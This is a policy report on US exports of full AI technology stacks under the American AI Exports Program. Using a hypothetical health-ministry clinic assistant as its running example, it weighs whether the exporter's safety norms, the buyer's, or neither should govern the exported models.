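# Exporting Full AI Stacks and Whose Safety Norms Travel with Them

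## What an exported AI stack contains and which safety norms can come with it

A full AI stack is an AI system sold as one package: chips and cloud services, tools that prepare data, models, security measures, and the applications people use at work. Governments have begun to promote sales of these packages abroad. The United States does so through a programme President Trump created in July 2025. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Chinese companies sell smaller "all-in-one" machines that bundle hardware with open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, mostly at home, though Huawei and iFlytek advertise one abroad. In these sales, the exporter is the selling state, the supplier is the company that sells the package, and the buyer is the state or national firm that receives it.

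An exported AI stack comes with safety norms, which are rules on how a model should behave, how people test it, how they protect it in use and what they may use it for. The supplier has usually trained the model to refuse certain requests, tested it, added filters and listed forbidden uses. The exporter may also have set conditions on the chips.

Suppose a health ministry buys a foreign AI package to run an advice assistant in its public clinics. A nurse asks about a drug overdose, a fifteen-year-old asks about contraception, and a patient types that she wants to die. The ministry, the supplier, the national firm that runs the servers or, for some matters, the exporter's government may have decided which of these messages the assistant answers and how, or checked that it behaves as intended in the national language. It is also possible that nobody did either. Much depends on how the supplier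 delivers the model.

### The five layers

President Trump's order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) sets out what a package must include. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), which invited companies to apply, sorts the parts into five layers.

The bottom layer is hardware and infrastructure: chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* lists Nvidia and AMD chips, Dell servers, and Amazon and Microsoft clouds as examples. The second layer is data pipelines and labelling systems, which move data to where a model can use it and tag text, images or video. The third is the models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The fourth is security measures for the models and systems, and the fifth is applications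 for particular jobs, such as those in hospitals, schools, farming, banking or defence.

For the fourth layer, the International Trade Administration asks applicants which cybersecurity standards they will meet, but it names no model safety standard, either for how a model should behave or for how anyone should evaluate it. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), the under secretary in charge speaks of building global AI on "American technology, standards, and values", but the standards his agency's notice names are all for cybersecurity.

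A real package can also contain several suppliers' norms. In November 2026 the Department of Commerce chose 33 groups of companies to sell abroad under what it now calls the American SI Exports Program (a presidential order replaced "AI" with "SI", for Super Intelligence, in US agencies' vocabulary). Salesforce, the business software company, leads one of the groups. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package with Salesforce's own cloud at the bottom, its Informatica unit handling the data, and AI agents on its Agentforce platform running on models from Salesforce and other companies. A refusal in such a system might come from whoever trained the model or from a rule in the platform above it, and a buyer who wants it changed would first have to find out which.

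### Where each norm sits

Alignment training shapes what a model will do, refuse and prioritize by adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. OpenAI, for instance, trains its models to follow a public document called the Model Spec. Copying the weights also copies the effects of that training. But whoever holds the weights can train the model further on new data (fine-tuning), which alters the same weights and can weaken the refusals.

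Deployment protections are outside the model's weights, in the software that serves the model to users. They include filters that check questions and answers, monitoring for misuse, and the power to close an account. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models that anyone can download, warns that some developers will have to add their own safeguards to match those in OpenAI's hosted products.

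Evaluations, meaning structured tests of a model's abilities, behaviour or protections, depend on the developer's staff, its test sets, and the risk framework that commits it to act on certain results. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it the way an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become in biology, chemistry and hacking. The health ministry would receive the report of such a test but not the team that ran it, and the report describes the model before any changes the ministry makes.

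The usage policy, which is part of the contract or licence, lists the uses the supplier permits and forbids. Conditions on security and end use are set outside that contract or licence, in export licences and agreements between governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) is typical in attaching rules on physical and remote access to the chips and requiring know-your-customer checks, in which an operator establishes who its clients are. Such conditions can bind the operator long after delivery. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a foreign data centre that later begins to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies will need a US licence to do so. But these conditions govern who may use the machines, so the health ministry could meet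 all of them with a model that refuses nothing.

How far a safety norm travels depends largely on how much the supplier must keep doing for it to work. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) classifies technical safeguards in roughly this way, by how much control over the deployment the developer or provider needs. It distinguishes removing dangerous knowledge from a model, training it to refuse, controlling it from outside with filters and detectors, and restricting who gets access. A supplier can do the training before the sale, but filters need someone to run them at the server, and access rules need someone who can shut users out. Alignment training goes wherever the weights go, but nothing stops whoever holds them from undoing it.

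### Transfer, localization and stripping

Three things can happen to a safety norm in the buyer's country. Transfer means the norm still applies there unchanged. Localization means someone has replaced or adjusted it to fit the buyer's law, language or policy. Stripping means someone has removed it or it has stopped working, and nothing has taken its place.

The clinic assistant could easily undergo all three. Transfer occurs when the ministry leaves alone the access rules and customer checks that come with the chips. Localization occurs because national law forbids clinics to advise anyone under sixteen on contraception without a parent, so the assistant declines such questions and refers the patient to a doctor. Stripping occurs because the supplier's filter for suicidal messages, developed mainly on English text, misses the same sentences in the national language, and neither the supplier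 nor the ministry builds another. Nobody chose to remove this protection, and it may be months before anyone notices the gap.

Localization can also make safety norms stricter, as it would if the ministry replaced the supplier's suicide protocol with a tougher one from its own psychiatric hospital. US officials present localization as a selling point. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) describes the American offer as sovereignty at the "deployment layer", in which partner countries decide how a system is configured and what rules govern its use, while the advanced chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American or under American control.

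Suppliers set their own limits on what a customer may adjust. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows local curricula, and lists what no local version may change. The company's "red lines", which include a ban on helping with mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction, apply to every deployment. In products that OpenAI itself provides to consumers, localization may alter language and tone but not the balance of facts, and where the law forces an omission, users will see a notice of what kind of information is missing and why. If a ministry built its own clinic assistant on an OpenAI model, the red lines would apply, but on this wording the assistant's users would have no promise of a notice.

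Some cases are hard to classify. A clause against surveillance may remain in the contract unchanged after the supplier can no longer detect breaches. A lawyer would call that transfer, but if the test is whether the norm still works in the clinics, it looks closer to stripping, unless the ministry or a court takes over enforcement.

### One ministry, three ways of delivering the model

In the simplest arrangement, the supplier hosts the model on servers it runs, either abroad or inside the country, and the clinics reach it over a network. The supplier can update the model, tighten a filter or close an account the same day. The ministry can write instructions for the assistant, add its own filters and test the system from outside, but it has no access to the model's internals and no guarantee that an updated version will behave like the current one. IFP prefers this arrangement for countries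 that are not close US allies because the supplier can check customers, keep records of use and revoke access.

The exporter's government can also restrict access through the supplier. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Clinics that relied on either model would have been without it for more than two weeks, regardless of the terms of their contract with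 the supplier.

Alternatively, a national firm runs a closed model on servers inside the country. Because the supplier wants to keep the model's weights secret, this relies on confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a chip processes it. The supplier sends the weights encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only in a protected area, after verifying that approved software is running there. The firm can send questions and get answers but can't read or edit the model. IFP cites Google's Distributed Cloud as roughly this kind of product, and argues that the same technique would let a buyer run its own evaluations of a closed model, for both standard dangers and compliance with national law.

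The firm controls everything outside the protected area: the user accounts, the logs, the instructions that precede each conversation, and any filter that the supplier has not sealed in with the model. The assistant might therefore keep its trained refusals but lose the monitoring around them. IFP itself would have the American company keep managing and monitoring the computing capacity, which may leave a national firm with less control than a ministry wants it to have.

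The supplier may instead hand over an open-weight model, whose parameters the holder can run and alter. OpenAI says in its gpt-oss model card that after release it can neither add protections nor revoke access. It publishes a usage policy with the models but cannot see what happens on the ministry's servers. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that access rules cannot work for such models and that outside controls cannot constrain someone who holds the weights. But they have a malicious user in mind. A health ministry can put a filter between the model and its patients, so a system built on open weights can still have safeguards. The ministry must find people to build the filter and to test the model again after every change. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for that work, which includes whether anyone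 has compared the altered model's safety with the original's, since safety properties "do not automatically transfer to derivatives".

The table shows who can, in practice, change or switch off each norm, not who has the legal authority to do so. In any of the three columns, the buyer's parliament can pass a law that binds the supplier, and the supplier can then comply or leave.

| Safety norm | Supplier hosts the model | National firm runs a closed model | Buyer holds open weights |
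|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Supplier | Supplier, through new versions, which the firm may decline to install | Buyer; the supplier cannot alter the delivered copy |
| Deployment protections | Supplier; the buyer can add more | National firm, except for filters sealed in with the model | Buyer, who must first build them |
| Evaluation | Supplier; the buyer can also test from outside | Supplier before delivery, buyer on the running copy | Supplier for the original, buyer for anything altered |
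| Usage policy | Supplier, who can enforce it by closing accounts | Supplier and buyer by contract; the supplier may not see a breach | Supplier writes it but cannot cut off a user who ignores it |
| Cybersecurity | Supplier | National firm for the servers, supplier for the sealed model | Buyer |
| End-use conditions | Exporter, who can also order the supplier to end access | Exporter, through licences for chips and updates | Exporter for the chips; it cannot recall the weights |

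Actual packages combine features from different columns. The US programme, for example, accepts some open-weight models if an American company deploys, fine-tunes and secures them. The supplier may then keep control of the filters even though the weights are public.

### Why reactors, telecom equipment and cloud services are useful comparisons

States have exported other technologies with rules attached for decades. When a state exports a reactor, inspectors can verify some of its conditions by accounting for nuclear material, but nobody can copy a reactor overnight or retrain it to behave differently, as they can an AI model. Governments in buyer countries have changed the protections in telecom equipment by demanding built-in interception and weaker encryption, but a telephone network only carries what people say, while a model composes the answer itself. Cloud services are the closest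 comparison, because the supplier keeps operating them after the sale and its home state retains power over the supplier. Chavez points to the CLOUD Act, under which US authorities can compel a provider to disclose data it stores abroad, and to European officials' fear of a "kill switch". But a ministry that changes cloud providers keeps the same files, whereas changing models alters the answers and refusals it gets to the same questions.

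## Three views of what should travel and where they disagree

The clinic assistant will have somebody's norms built into it, whether or not anyone at the ministry chose them. People who write about AI exports disagree about whose norms these should be, and most hold one of three views. On the *export view*, the exporter's standards travel with its technology, and this is good. On the *sovereignty view*, the buyer should set the norms because its citizens will live with the system. On the *neglect view*, safety tends to be left out of the deal altogether, because the seller, the buyer and the agency promoting the sale all gain from closing it quickly, while other people bear much of the risk.

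The neglect view is mainly a prediction about incentives, so a person can hold it along with either of the other two. An official may think American standards should travel and still suspect that nobody has included them in the package.

Much of the American side of the argument is on public record. In October 2025 the International Trade Administration published a request for information on its planned exports programme in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It asked 28 questions and received 238 comments. The agency asked what role foreign countries should play in forming the groups of sellers, what conditions beyond existing law those groups should meet to get federal support, and how far the government should use the programme to spread "high-quality technical standards abroad". It did not ask how an exported model should behave or who should test it, though a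 commenter could have raised either under the question on conditions. The agency expected most answers to come from private companies, so the buyers' case has to come mostly from other sources.

### The exporter's standards travel, and should

The argument for the export view runs roughly as follows:

- Premise 1: Defaults persist. A buyer who installs a foreign stack will mostly keep the standards and settings that come with it.
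- Premise 2: Dependence gives leverage. A buyer who needs the exporter's chips, updates and cloud services has reason to respect the exporter's conditions.
- Premise 3: A refused sale goes to China, and Chinese norms come with it.
- Conclusion: The exporter should sell as widely as security allows, and its standards will spread as a result.

The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* states most plainly that defaults persist. It predicts that as American technology spreads abroad, "so too will our usage and development standards", and that these standards will determine whose values prevail. *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), a comment from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats persistence as a goal. It argues that if other countries build on American infrastructure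 and standards, American and allied sellers will have a lasting advantage over Chinese ones.

This is plausible for technical standards. Once a hospital keeps its records in a particular data format, everything it buys later has to fit that format, and switching gets more expensive every year. A model's refusals may not persist in the same way, because nothing else has to fit them. The ministry can change what the assistant tells a fifteen-year-old by rewriting a paragraph of instructions, and the rest of the stack will still work.

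IFP's *America's AI Exports Program*, the think tank's response to the request, concludes that the United States has the leverage to influence how other countries get access to AI infrastructure for years to come. It cites estimates that Chinese manufacturers made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, far fewer than China itself needs, and puts American vendors' output for the year at about 11 million. IFP prefers cloud services to one-off chip sales partly because subscriptions tie the supplier's commercial success to the buyer's long-term dependence. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's call for proposals, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, described that dependence more politely, calling America the "indispensable engine" of AI for its partners and allies.

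The warning about China comes mostly from industry. CCIA (2025), a technology and communications trade association, argues that if American firms leave demand unmet, competitors from "countries of concern" will meet it, "embedding their technologies and norms into the foundational layers" of emerging digital economies. Washington Technology's *Industry calls for US leadership in AI as a democratic imperative* (2025) quotes OpenAI's comment, in which Benjamin Schwartz, the company's head of infrastructure partnerships and policy, contrasts a closed Chinese stack built for surveillance with an American one that is "democratic, market-driven, and safety-aligned". He expects each government to end up with one or the other, even if it never chooses.

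In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that America is the world's supplier of computing power and should export it, "just not to China". Extending this argument to norms for models requires assuming that buyers of American chips will run American models on them. IFP doubts that this happens automatically and warns that hardware-only sales give Chinese companies a chance to put their own platforms and applications on American machines.

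The premise about leverage is also in tension with the premise about China. An exporter cannot demand much from a buyer who can easily turn to a Chinese supplier, but if the buyer has no alternative, refusing the sale does not send the buyer to China, and the exporter has less reason to hurry. Which case applies depends on the layer of the stack. Buyers have few alternatives for advanced chips in large numbers, and CNAS notes that China has kept its limited output for domestic use. They have many alternatives for models, since anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model. The exporter's leverage is therefore nearly the reverse of what the export view requires. It is strongest over chips, where the norms concern who may use the machines, and weakest over models, where the norms concern what the assistant tells a patient.

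A defender can answer that the exporter could tie the layers together. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, raises the concern that Washington could make access to restricted parts of the stack depend on buying American technology throughout. The exporter could also make that access depend on accepting safety norms.

In IFP's gentler proposal, sellers would include a "sovereign evaluations toolkit", the software and hardware a buyer needs to run its own tests of American models. IFP suggests aligning the tests with those of CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, which would in effect export American evaluation standards along with the models. This is probably the best version of the export view, because the buyer gets an independent check it has reason to want and adopts the exporter's methods without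 being forced to.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from two models. The order arrived while companies were still applying to the exports programme, and Axios reported in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that officials and Anthropic staff still disagreed several days later. According to a legal analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the Commerce Department had sent companies this kind of private letter before, but the breadth of this one was "unprecedented".

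Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the embargo badly damaged the administration's own export strategy. Kerry was acting secretary of commerce in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance sent European governments looking for other suppliers. The Obama administration responded with declassification, an independent review and new safeguards, but the distrust persisted. If Kerry's comparison is right, each use of this sort of leverage weakens it by giving buyers another reason to leave.

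Still, the exporter's government seems to have used its control over access to obtain stricter safeguards, as supporters of the export view would expect. Cody (2026) writes in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the administration lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Commerce's Kessler defended the order before Congress as based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global reports. But Cody concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. A foreign health ministry also could not have read the letter, so it could not have planned around it.

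### The buyer should set the norms

Hardly anyone openly denies that a buyer may make its own rules. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) attack "AI sovereignty" as protectionist in effect, but accept that partner countries can "set the rules for how AI works within their borders", as long as they do not exclude American firms or favour their own.

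The dispute is over how much power goes with that right. CCIA wants foreign governments to have a "consultative but not directive" role in forming the groups of sellers. It considers laws that force companies to disclose source code, model weights or training data to be trade barriers, along with obligations that depend on how much computing power a developer used. CCIA would not bar countries with such laws from the programme, but it would have the US government press them to change. Washington Technology reports that Amazon's cloud division also wants American diplomats to argue for "innovation-friendly" rules abroad. The US might therefore object to a law that requires a health ministry to inspect a model's weights before the model is used with patients.

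Buyers often talk about sovereignty but mean different things by it. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) collects several definitions. Honduras launched a national AI platform in the name of "national ownership" and "data sovereignty". Britain's AI minister spoke of the state having enough "strategic leverage" to secure access to the technology. In February 2026, delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration that defined AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign platforms. The Trump administration defines it as owning and using the best technology, which in practice means American technology, and CNAS doubts that many buyers will accept this definition.

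CNAS wrote in April that fears of American "kill switches" might be overblown, but the June order made them harder to dismiss. Kerry reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, called the order "another wake-up call" for Europe. An EU commissioner told Europeans to avoid depending on an unpredictable Washington for strategic capabilities, according to ZN.UA's *Штучний інтелект стає геополітичною зброєю* ("Artificial intelligence is becoming a geopolitical weapon"). An article in Just Security describes India as hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because the United States has moved away from rules-based export controls. Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects.

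These statements concern who can switch a model off, who holds the data, and whose industry benefits, not what the model should refuse. A country could be completely independent in this sense and still run a model with no safety training. So an appeal to sovereignty is not enough to show that the buyer should set *safety* norms.

This argument rests mainly on legitimacy. Countries differ on whether a clinic may advise a fifteen-year-old on contraception without telling her parents. A developer in California who trains one answer into the model is in effect making policy for a country where nobody elected her. The ministry must also obey its own country's laws, whatever the supplier's usage policy permits.

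People in the country also have local knowledge, such as which names the pharmacies use for a drug, which rumour set off violence before the last election, and how a teenager there is likely to say that she wants to die. A supplier who tests mainly in English will miss much of this. CNAS reported in 2025 that Chinese open-weight models beat American alternatives in a wide variety of languages, including less widely spoken ones, which is a reason to doubt that American suppliers have these languages covered.

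Some Americans accept much of this. In a 2025 speech that IFP quotes with approval, Kratsios told delegates at a meeting of Asia-Pacific governments that he wanted them to have "AI sovereignty, data privacy, and technical customization". *America's AI Export Strategy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), argues that Washington should respect other nations' right to regulate and tax, provided that they do not discriminate, or risk pushing them toward Chinese alternatives. On this account, American inflexibility would drive buyers to China, which reverses the export view's premise.

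An American package could include a local model, because the programme can make an exception for a "national champion". GPPi gives the example of a group that sells in France, with the French developer Mistral supplying the models and US companies the hardware. In that case the alignment training would be French too. But the exception would apply only in the champion's home country, so it would not help a country without its own developer. GPPi also describes a trade-off for Europe, which can back its own suppliers and accept weaker models for now, or buy the leading technology and remain open to coercion.

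The government that buys the stack and the people who have to use it may want opposite things. If a model refuses to help identify protesters from photographs, the refusal protects citizens from the government that bought it, but a government free to set the norms could remove that protection first. The word "sovereign" can refer to a security service's decision about dissidents as well as a parliament's decision about clinics. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) describes a new Russian law that puts domestic models under state control, an arrangement Moscow now hopes to export.

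A defender of the sovereignty view can restrict it to governments that citizens can vote out. If the view rests on citizens' right to govern themselves, it doesn't justify letting any other government strip their protections. This is consistent, but it means the view doesn't apply to many buyers.

A better reply is that the exporter does not protect these citizens either. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a deal that lets Qatar, a hereditary monarchy, buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips. *American AI Exports Program* (2025), a comment by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), would give priority to "frontline democracies", but its tests for a buyer cover foreign investment, export controls, cybersecurity and the screening of student visas, not how the buyer treats the people who will use the system. IFP does single out countries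 with a record of using technology for human rights abuses. For them it suggests stronger cybersecurity and chips that verify their location, but verifying a chip's location does not protect dissidents in those countries.

So the objection defeats the simplest form of the sovereignty view but gives little support to the export view. The sovereignty view can be repaired by dividing norms according to whom they protect. The buyer has a strong claim to decide ordinary domestic matters such as contraceptive advice, but no special claim over norms against helping with pathogens or attacks on foreign banks, because the likely victims abroad have no vote in the buyer's country. Where a norm protects citizens from their own government, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few protections they have. OpenAI's approach roughly follows this pattern, with a fixed list of "red lines" and local variation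 allowed around it, though a private company drew those lines.

Leicht's complaint in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* is more practical. He argues that many importing governments do not know what they are doing, citing plans to train frontier models on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and to run every model at home in a country with record electricity prices. He would rather have American firms build and run the data centres. Local control can also backfire. CNAS describes how Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three regional data centres in the United Arab Emirates, where rules that keep data inside the country limited customers' backup options abroad.

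A government that misjudges what to buy may well misjudge what to test. This is a reason to help buyers, but it does not show that anyone else should decide for them. CNAS recommends local partners and points to Honduras, where the California firm MeetKai worked through Hondutel, the state telephone company. Such a partner brings regulatory standing and knowledge of the country, but it may not employ anyone who can evaluate a model.

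### Safety drops out of the sale

The export and sovereignty views both assume that someone in the negotiation cares which safety norms apply. According to the neglect view, often no one does, and this can happen without anyone having bad intentions.

The seller wants revenue, and GPPi notes that investors are pressing the American companies that have spent heavily on AI infrastructure to produce some. The buyer wants a working system and something to announce. According to IFP, many governments have high ambitions for AI but no clear idea of what they need it for, which leaves them poorly placed to write safety terms. The agency wants deals. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) reports that contracts won with government help since January 2025 are worth more than five times the $73.4 billion won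 in the same period under President Biden. That total is not limited to AI, but it shows that the department measures success by the value of deals, which gives it little reason to hold up a contract over a suicide filter in a language that none of its staff can read.

IFP dislikes such headline figures because a data centre that never opens can still count toward them. It would instead measure how soon the centres start operating, how fully customers use them, whether customers renew their contracts, and how much private capital follows public money. These are better measures of adoption, but none of them tests whether the suicide filter works.

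Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration must treat the programme as economic statecraft and not as a vehicle for "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". Their criticism is about what the programme achieves for the United States and implies no particular view about alignment, but it does bear on incentives. An agency that can take credit for deals that would have closed without it has reason to approve many of them and ask little of each. GPPi has a similar worry, and adds that the department selects groups largely at its discretion, without clear criteria or scores. Such a process allows officials to weigh safety but doesn't require them to.

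The risk falls largely on those who did not negotiate the contract. They include the patient who types that she wants to die, and a hospital in a third country if someone uses a model without its protections to break into the hospital's network.

The answers to the request for information are some evidence for this view, because the agency had asked directly about conditions for support. FDD wants sellers to disclose foreign owners with a stake of 10 percent, or 5 percent in sectors such as health care and defence, and to meet high cyber and physical security standards set by NIST, the US standards agency. It says nothing about how the models should behave. SEMI (2025), the chip industry's association, stresses cybersecurity, supply chains and licensing that prevents misuse or diversion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Exports Program Comments* suggest certifying "trusted partners" by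 criteria such as alignment on export controls and security standards. The Center for Data Innovation would drop talk of values and sell on economic and security benefits.

IFP's evaluation toolkit is an exception. Anthropic's comment may be another, since the company asked for harmonized standards to ensure that AI products work transparently and successfully. These comments are a handful of the 238, and they come from organizations that have reason to think about chips and China, so they cannot show that nobody asked for more. They do fit what the neglect view predicts, because theft, smuggling and espionage hurt the exporter, whose think tanks and trade associations write in about them, while people harmed by a bad answer in a foreign clinic are unlikely to have heard of the docket.

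One could object that export terms are the wrong place to look for safety norms, because suppliers do a lot of safety work that no export rule requires. If the supplier has done the work, it hardly matters that the exporter never asked for it. OpenAI, for example, attacked its own open-weight model before releasing it. Customers care about safety as well. If a ministry's assistant gives lethal advice, newspapers will report it, and the supplier may lose the contract. CCIA counts trustworthy architecture as a competitive advantage of American technology.

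This objection probably rules out the strongest version of the neglect view, that nothing safety-related survives the sale. But a supplier's commercial interest extends only to harms that customers notice and can trace. It is weaker when a filter fails silently in one language or when the victim is not a party to the contract. It is also weaker when several companies supply a package together, because the model developer, the platform company and the national operator can each assume that one of the others has tested the final system.

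One remedy is to attach safety conditions to export support. CNAS proposes a modest version, in which the programme would promote open-weight models only if they have passed rigorous evaluations for dangerous capabilities. IFP would give priority to packages that adopt baseline security measures, and suggests that the licensing bureau could process their applications faster. Officials could add other safety conditions, such as a test of the finished system in the buyer's language. The Center for Data Innovation would presumably object, since it fears that government involvement will slow exports, but a company that dislikes the conditions could forgo the support and sell anyway.

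That is also the weakness of the remedy. If industry would pursue many of these deals regardless, as Winter-Levy and Tawil's criticism implies, then many sellers can refuse the conditions. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* puts the unused lending capacity of the government's Export-Import Bank at more than $100 billion. IFP estimates that this bank and the government's development lender together have about $305 billion for the next six years, for projects of every kind, while it expects the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Conditions on loans would therefore matter most to smaller sellers and in poorer markets, where financing can decide whether a deal happens. Conditions on chip licences would have more force, because a seller cannot get the licence anywhere else, but the remedy for neglect would then depend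 on the same leverage as the export view.

The other remedy is a common international minimum standard, so that no seller loses a contract to a competitor who skipped the tests. Kerry suggests reviewing models, including the most advanced, through the existing international network of AI safety institutes. If Chinese suppliers did not adopt the standard, sellers competing with them would still have an incentive to skip the tests.

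CCIA proposes mutual recognition, which looks similar. A company shows compliance in one country, and other countries accept the result. This could spread a decent test with little duplicated work. But if the exporter ran the test in English on the original model, a buyer who accepts the result gives up the chance to test the altered model in the buyer's own language, which is the test the buyer most needs.

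### Five questions that divide the views

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and evidence could narrow it. Five questions matter most.

1. Do exporters ask for safety, or only for security? If American standards are to travel in any sense that matters to a patient, exporters must ask for more than locked server rooms and vetted customers. The neglect view predicts that they will not. Comments on a draft programme are only wishes, so the terms of licences and signed deals are better evidence.

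2. Do protections persist once the buyer operates the system? Buyers of reactors, telephone networks and cloud services have had years to keep or drop the rules that came with them. If they mostly kept the rules with nobody checking, the claim that defaults persist gains a good deal. If they kept only the rules that somebody inspected, the credit belongs to the inspectors.

3. Can the supplier intervene later, and should it? A supplier who can cut off an abusive customer can also, on its government's orders, cut off a clinic. People who hold the export view tend to see the protection, and people who hold the sovereignty view tend to see the threat. Advance notice and published reasons might settle part of the quarrel, though an emergency may leave no time for either.

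4. Does alignment survive adaptation? Suppose a model keeps its refusals after fine-tuning on text in the national language. Then a buyer can localize without losing much, and the export and sovereignty views are easier to reconcile than their holders suppose. If ordinary fine-tuning wears the refusals down, a well-meaning ministry will strip protections that it wanted to keep. Experiments can answer this, and arguments about legitimacy or about China cannot.

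5. Can anyone test the result? The supplier tested the original model and may never see the altered one. The buyer has the altered one but perhaps nobody who can evaluate it. Without a test, neither of them can tell whether a norm has transferred or merely stayed in the paperwork. A toolkit helps only if someone in the country can run it in the national language, and has the authority to keep the assistant out of the clinics when it fails.

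## What US export deals require of sellers and buyers

The published terms of American AI exports are mostly about security. They cover who owns the companies in a deal, who can enter the data centre and who rents the machines. In one 2024 agreement, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 also promised "responsible" AI, but the text is not public.

### From an executive order to 33 packages

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, and President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which set up the exports programme. The plan told agencies to facilitate deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", as quoted in *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The order states a wider purpose, that the United States must ensure its AI standards and "governance models are adopted worldwide" (Federal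 Register, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025).

The order's instructions do not repeat the phrase "governance models", which could easily include rules for testing a medical assistant. Each proposal must cover the five layers, name target countries, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, list the federal help sought, and comply with export controls. The only instructions about other countries' rules are for the secretary of state, and they are mostly about removing obstacles to sales. The secretary should help partners foster "pro-innovation" regulation and study foreign rules that might hold American products back.

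The Commerce Department opened the call for proposals on 1 April 2026. By the 30 June deadline, companies had submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). Stan reports that Commerce named the first 33 groups on 16 November. The other 45 may have failed or still be under review. A group that fails can revise its proposal and apply again.

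The winners get a place on a "menu" that US commercial diplomats show to foreign buyers. They also get referrals to lenders such as the Export-Import Bank and priority when they apply for export licences, but they aren't guaranteed a licence, a loan or a customer. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the bank launched its own ExportAI initiative in May.

Each of the 33 groups must be able to deliver all five layers, but a buyer may order only some of them. A health ministry could buy the chips and data tools, skip the security layer, and run a model from elsewhere. In a second phase, which the Department of Commerce scheduled to open on 30 November, sellers do not have to offer the full stack either. The department's *AI Consortia* explains that these "on-demand" groups form around a single deal and cover only the layers it requires. This flexibility suits buyers who worry about lock-in.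 But if a supplier's protections are in one layer, they reach the ministry's clinics only when the ministry orders that layer.

### The call for proposals, clause by clause

The International Trade Administration's April notice is the fullest public statement of what the United States wants from sellers, and most of its conditions concern nationality.

For hardware, at least 51 percent of the value should be US content, which includes American inputs, assembly and services. This is a presumption, so a package can still be rejected if it reaches 51 percent or selected if it falls short.

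Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that holds a model's intellectual property. A "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, may not own or control the company at all.

The exception for open-weight models that an American company adapts and secures excludes models from countries of concern. A group could therefore build on a French open-weight model but not on Qwen or DeepSeek, no matter how thoroughly an American company had reworked them. Of all the clauses, this one comes closest to addressing the need for someone to look after a model once its weights are public, but it specifies only who does the fine-tuning, not how the model should behave afterwards. The package would still qualify if the American company weakened the model's refusals while teaching it the national language.

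A proposal may include a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" that supplies the models, the largest share of the hardware layer, or both. The proposal must explain why including the company serves the US national interest, but it does not have to explain how the company trains or tests its models. In such a case, the secretary of commerce can waive the ownership rule for models and the hardware presumption, but cannot waive the ban on companies from countries of concern or the requirement to describe privacy and security measures.

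That duty falls on the "anchor member", the American company that leads the group. It must describe the measures in the package and the American cybersecurity standards they meet, "or comparable frameworks appropriate to the target market". The notice gives two examples, both from NIST. The Cybersecurity Framework is a general guide to managing the risk of attack, from listing equipment to recovering after a breach. Special Publication 800-53B sets baseline controls for information systems, such as access rules, audit logs and backups, with stricter baselines for systems whose failure would do more damage. These controls don't check whether an AI model's advice is safe, so a clinic system could meet all of them while its assistant recommends a lethal dose.

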